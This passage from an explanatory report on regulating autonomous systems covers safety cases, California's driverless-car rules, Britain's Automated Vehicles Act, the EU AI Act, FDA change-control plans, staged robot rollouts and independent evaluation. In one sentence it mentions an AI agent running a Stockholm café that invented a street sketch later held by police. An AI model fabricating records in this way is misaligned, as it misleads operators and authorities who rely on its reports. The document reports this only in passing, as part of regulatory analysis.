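| Restrict or withdraw | Credible evidence of a serious hazard, even from one event | None needed: a good overall rate is no reason to wait |
| Lift a restriction | Tests of the specific fault | A quiet period in which the restriction kept the system away from the hazard |

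The amount of evidence required should depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. One well-documented event can justify restricting a system, because a needless restriction costs money but can end within weeks. An expansion needs a longer record because it exposes more people to any undetected fault.

### Safety cases

Some regulators now ask for this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with one main claim, for example that a delivery robot will injure fewer than one person per 100,000 hours on the sidewalks of a certain town. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for example that the robot detects people, stops in time, and rarely hurts anyone in a collision at its top speed. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as track tests or field records, and a list of the assumptions behind it.

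This structure helps reviewers find the weak point. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars won't pass a school bus picking up children, because an unsure car stops and asks a remote assistant, who gives the right answer. In the Austin event of January 2026, the car did stop and ask, but the assistant's answer was wrong. A reviewer with the argument laid out this way would see immediately that the step relying on the assistant had failed.

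Field data usually disprove a claim faster than they confirm one. If one car drives into a deep creek, that disproves the claim that the cars always stop before deep water. Supporting a claim that they fail in fewer than 1% of floods takes about 300 floods without a failure. Field data can also disprove an assumption even when every test result is correct. A company could correctly report that its remote staff answer within seconds on an ordinary day, but its argument would still fail in a blackout if it assumed that only a few cars need help at once.

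Before deployment, developers should give each claim in a safety case a measurement and a value that would show the claim to be false. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. Without them, a safety case can become a document that a company writes once to get a permit. The company also chooses the arguments, so reviewers have to look for hazards the case leaves out as well as check the ones it includes.

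### California's driverless-vehicle rules

California's updated rules, which the state approved on April 28, 2026, require a safety case with every application to test or deploy driverless vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 topics the safety case must cover, including remote operations, cybersecurity and incident investigation. Federal policy is looser. NHTSA has long encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, but these are voluntary and the agency doesn't approve them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Covington also notes that California's permits depend on there being no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

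A company must first test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble each intended domain. It must then drive them at least 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for a commercial permit. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, some of which can be driven outside California.

These distances are too short to show that crashes are rare. In the IIHS study, human drivers had one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 13% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. The minimum mileage gives faults some time to appear, but a regulator has to rely mostly on the safety case and on what the company reports about those miles.

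The reports include "system failures" in which the test driver took over. Companies must include a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have done no harm. But the rules define a system failure as a malfunction, which may leave a loophole. A car that starts to pass a school bus because its software misjudges the situation may be working as its developers built it, so a company could argue that the driver's takeover doesn't have to be reported.

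A company that wants to expand needs approval for any of seven changes: a different level of automation, new road types, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, new areas, new days or hours, fewer restricted conditions, or a new vehicle model. For ordinary cars, the application requires at least 25,000 test miles. Software updates aren't on the list. Waymo's faulty September 2025 software release changed how its cars behaved around school buses but not their roads, speeds or hours, so it wouldn't have needed approval even under the new rules.

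California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the DMV to limit a commercial fleet's size or domain and to require a person on board. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It warned of such a hazard when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. A company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime.

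To end a restriction, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied. The rules don't specify a test for this, so the DMV should announce one when it imposes the restriction. For closed freeway lanes, it could require the car to avoid 60 closures in a row with a safety driver ready to take over. By the zero-event rule, that would rule out a failure rate above 5%.

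Companies with commercial permits must report their mileage every quarter, which gives the state a measure of each company's exposure. They must also report immobilizations, but only when a car blocks a lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Cars that waited for a remote assistant during the San Francisco blackout and then drove on wouldn't count. The quarterly reports also omit the number of requests for remote assistance, so the state could miss the same problem again.

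The rules are in force, though California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the state is phasing in some provisions. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to Covington, the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action against the rules, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

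### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 but is still writing the detailed rules. Under the Act, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how they drive. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft safety principles for deciding which vehicles qualify. The ten principles aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

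That is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody has mileage data for careful drivers alone. The government also plans to use the principles to evaluate each fleet's performance every year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). It will therefore need a substitute benchmark, and should choose one before the first results arrive so that neither the company nor its critics can pick the one that suits them.

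The annual evaluation is a strength of the British approach because it means field data can confirm or overturn the original decision. The Act also allows the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or provide false information.

The consultation on the principles closed on September 9, 2026, and the government expects to complete the full framework by late 2027. The parts of the Act that provide a legal basis for driverless taxi and bus services have already taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. An earlier law from 2018 allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

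### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Live facial recognition is one, and an agent that hires and manages staff, like Andon's, would probably be another. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate vehicle law.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows developers to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before they meet all the Act's requirements. The developer submits a plan to a national authority, and if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. A test can last six months, with a possible extension of six more. Participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, and can leave at any time. The developer must also make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit software that gives advice, such as hiring recommendations,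 better than machines that move among people, because a collision can't be reversed.

Article 60 originally covered systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (Taylor Wessing, *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*). The European Commission proposed extending it to AI built into regulated products (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes to the rules on real-world testing among the provisions of the final amendment, which took effect in July 2026.

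After a system goes on sale, Article 72 requires its provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means following a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. The amendment also revised these requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This rule discourages providers from installing a fix before anyone else can examine the fault, but it doesn't prevent them from switching the system off.

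The amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that these dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 60, 72 and 73 are in other chapters, so their own dates may not have moved. But the postponed sections include the definition of a high-risk system, and without it the duties in Articles 72 and 73 cover little, so in practice they will probably start on the new dates.

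### Planned software changes in medical devices

US medical device law has the most developed answer to the problem of updates. Since December 2022, it has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for a new device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and what risks the changes could bring. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Any other change that could significantly affect safety needs a new review. The FDA published final advisory guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

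For breast-screening software like that in the MASAI trial, a plan could allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of mammograms doesn't fall. It couldn't sensibly let the software dismiss mammograms without a radiologist, because the trial didn't test that. Tests on stored mammograms also can't show whether radiologists read less carefully once the software improves, so some updates would need to be tested with radiologists.

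The same approach could work for driverless cars. A company would agree in advance which updates it may release on its own, which past failures each version must handle in simulation, and when it must go back to the previous version. Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first would help catch common faults but not rare ones. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks across Waymo's whole fleet, so 1% of the cars would have had about a one in nine chance of receiving any in that time. Simulated or staged encounters with school buses would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

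| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of software updates |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | In force, with some provisions phased in | No approval unless the update involves one of seven listed changes |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Partly in force; full framework expected by late 2027 | Detailed rules still to come |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | New assessment for substantial changes that the provider didn't plan in advance |
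| US medical device law | In force; guidance advisory | Planned changes allowed within limits that the FDA has accepted |

### An example of staged expansion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to run 100 delivery robots on a town's sidewalks, each for ten hours a day. The town will accept at most one injury needing medical treatment per 100,000 robot-hours, which is the rate it estimates for the bicycle couriers who do the job now. The company has already tested braking and contact forces on a closed course, and the town sets three stages.

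| Stage | Robots | What the stage must rule out | Hours needed with no event | Hours needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person walks beside each robot | 10 | More than one prevented collision per 1,000 hours | 3,500 | 5,200 |
| 2. No escort, one district | 20 | More than one injury per 10,000 hours | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| 3. No escort, whole town | 100 | More than one injury per 100,000 hours | 350,000 | 520,000 |

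In stage 1, the escorts would prevent most injuries, so the town counts the times an escort had to stop a robot from hitting someone. An outside reviewer decides from the recordings which stops qualify.

The required hours are slightly longer than the ordinary Poisson limits because the plan gives the company two chances to pass. A fleet exactly at the limit would cause 3.5 events on average in the shorter period and 5.2 in the longer one. It passes if it has no event in the shorter period, or exactly one there and none in the extension. The chance of this is:

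e^(−3.5) + 3.5 × e^(−5.2) = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

The risk of approving a fleet at the limit therefore stays just below 5%.

From stage 2 onwards, the town also requires that robots need remote help no more than once per 20 robot-hours. At that rate, 100 robots make five requests an hour, and if each takes three minutes, the requests occupy one person for a quarter of the time. But the company must also pass a drill in which all 100 robots need help at once. That creates 300 minutes of work, which would take a team of three 100 minutes. The robots therefore have to be able to move aside and wait without blocking a wheelchair user or a crossing.

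The town writes down when it will stop the trial. A second event ends any stage, and the company must find the causes and repeat the previous stage. If this happens in stage 1, the company goes back to the closed course. A death or permanent disability stops every robot regardless of the count. If interventions exceed the limit for two weeks in a row, the company must halve the fleet until they fall. If the company hides an injury, it loses its permit, because all the calculations depend on a complete count.

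The stopping rule matters most at the start of stage 3. Passing stage 2 rules out only rates above one injury per 10,000 hours, and a fleet at that rate would injure 35 people in 350,000 hours. With the stopping rule, it would stop at its second injury, after about 20 days on average.

If nothing goes wrong, the three stages take 560 days. A test under Article 60 can last only about a year, so a limit meant to protect participants can also make the test too short to show that injuries are rare.

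### How one injury changes the decision

Suppose the robots have completed 200,000 hours of stage 3 without an injury. Then one of them backs out of a doorway and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. As the company points out, one injury in 200,000 hours is half the permitted rate, but the record is now compatible with a rate as high as one injury per 42,000 hours, compared with one per 67,000 before the accident. Under the plan, the fleet now needs 520,000 hours instead of 350,000. The remaining time rises from 150 days to 320, and another injury would end the stage.

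The cause of an accident matters as much as the number of accidents. On the day of the accident, the town bans robots from reversing out of doorways. It also obtains the robot's log and has evaluators recreate the accident with a dummy. If the robot hits the dummy in six of 20 attempts, the fault is systematic. The earlier 200,000 hours are weak evidence about doorways, because the robots rarely reversed out of them. The company has to correct the fault and complete 60 attempts without contact before the town lifts the ban. If the robot never hits the dummy, the accident may have involved something the evaluators failed to recreate, so the ban stays while they look for it.

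The injury stays in the count even after a successful fix. Otherwise the company could dismiss every injury as the result of a fault it had since corrected, and the fleet could never fail the evaluation. If the fix changes how the robots move in general, the town must also decide how many of the hours logged before the fix still count.

This plan will sometimes stop a good fleet. A fleet five times safer than the limit still has about a one in four chance of failing stage 3. The town could reduce that risk by allowing more injuries over a longer period, but that would delay the decision, and more people could be hurt in the meantime.

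### Who holds the evidence

The operator of a robot fleet has the logs but may not know what happened afterwards. A pedestrian who feels fine at the scene may go to hospital the next day. Staff at the site know about the hospital visit, the blocked doorway and the porter who keeps moving the robot, but they can't see the software version or the sensor data. The developer of a general AI model inside the robot may see none of this information. For example, Andon's Stockholm café ran on Google's Gemini. Andon had the agent's records and the police had the sketch of the street that the agent invented, but Google may not have known about either.

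The AI Act only partly solves this problem. Developers of general models must give documentation to the companies that build on those models, and organisations that use a high-risk system must tell its provider about serious incidents. But the provider has no clear duty to pass these reports on to the model's developer. If the same flaw in a model caused accidents with a hospital robot and a warehouse robot, the two robots' providers might each investigate what looked like an isolated event.

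| From | To | What should flow |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Regulator | Exposure, harm, interventions and software version, by place and month |
| Site | Operator and regulator | Injuries, blockages and extra work for staff, including those the robot didn't record |
| Operator | Model developer | The model's inputs and outputs around a failure, with the physical result |
| Model developer | Operator | Known weaknesses, and notice before a model changes or is withdrawn |
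| Regulator | Other operators and sites | Warnings about faults that other systems may share |

Comparing separate records can also show how many collisions are missing from both. Suppose an operator logs 25 collisions, a town's staff record 20, and 16 appear in both lists. The operator caught 80% of the collisions the staff saw. If it also caught 80% of the others, the true total is about 31, although the two lists together contain only 29. This method assumes the lists are independent. If the same gentle bumps tend to be missing from both, the true total is higher.

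### What independent evaluators need

Independent evaluators need the operator's exposure data and logs, and they need to choose which logs to examine themselves. If they check 300 randomly chosen robot-days against video and find no unreported collision, they can rule out unreported collisions on more than 1% of days. A sample chosen by the operator couldn't support that conclusion. Evaluators also need the dates of software changes, permission to run unannounced tests, and the right to publish unfavourable results. Their payment must not depend on the outcome. Because video often shows passers-by, evaluators may have to view it on the operator's premises or in blurred form.

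California lets the DMV consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, which partly resolves the tension between access and independence that Lin and colleagues describe. Covington reports that contracts will keep the material confidential. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share the material, but makes the experts' conclusions harder for others to check.

Evaluators should examine both how an organisation works and its results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls this "assurance" and distinguishes it from an audit, which mainly examines outcomes after deployment. The procedure includes interviews with everyone from managers to the people a system affects, a rating scale for the organisation's practices, and a report with recommendations. At a robotaxi company, such interviews might have revealed how little time remote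 assistants have to answer. Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool, and interviewed six experts about it. Neither tool controls a machine, and the study doesn't establish that organisations with better practices have safer systems.

### Delay and consent

The strongest argument against strict evidence requirements is that people are also hurt without the new system. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. At four million miles a week, that is about 640 fewer injury crashes a year if each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one. A rule that kept the fleet off the road for another year would have left those miles to human drivers.

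This argument relies on knowing that Waymo's fleet turned out well, but a regulator has to decide before it knows how a fleet will turn out. Suppose one new fleet will have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and another will have twice as many as human drivers. If each drives 10 million miles, the first prevents about 30 injury crashes and the second adds about 38, so admitting both causes more crashes than it prevents. If the regulator recognises the dangerous fleet and stops it after two million miles, that fleet adds only about eight, and admitting both prevents about 22.

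The result depends heavily on how quickly the regulator can recognise a dangerous fleet. That favours modest mileage requirements at the start, combined with small fleets, complete reporting and stopping rules that the regulator applies. Even high mileage requirements before launch can't show that serious harm is rare, and they give an advantage to companies that can afford years of testing. But light entry requirements are hard to defend where a regulator has no reliable counts or hesitates to stop a popular service.

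A good overall result doesn't mean that the people put at risk consented. The eight extra crashes would injure people who never agreed to a trial, and they aren't the same people who benefit from the safer fleet. Pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them the way passengers can choose another taxi. California requires companies to notify local authorities before driverless operation begins, but not to get residents' consent. Asking every pedestrian would be impossible, so people need to be protected through public notice, a local body with the power to refuse, guaranteed compensation, and stages small enough that few people face the early risk.

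The case for deploying quickly also depends on what the system replaces. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so delay could lead to more deaths if the new cars are safer. A delivery robot that replaces a hospital porter, or an agent that manages a café, prevents little harm by arriving a year earlier. In those cases waiting mainly hurts the company, which is a much weaker reason to expose bystanders to an unmeasured risk.
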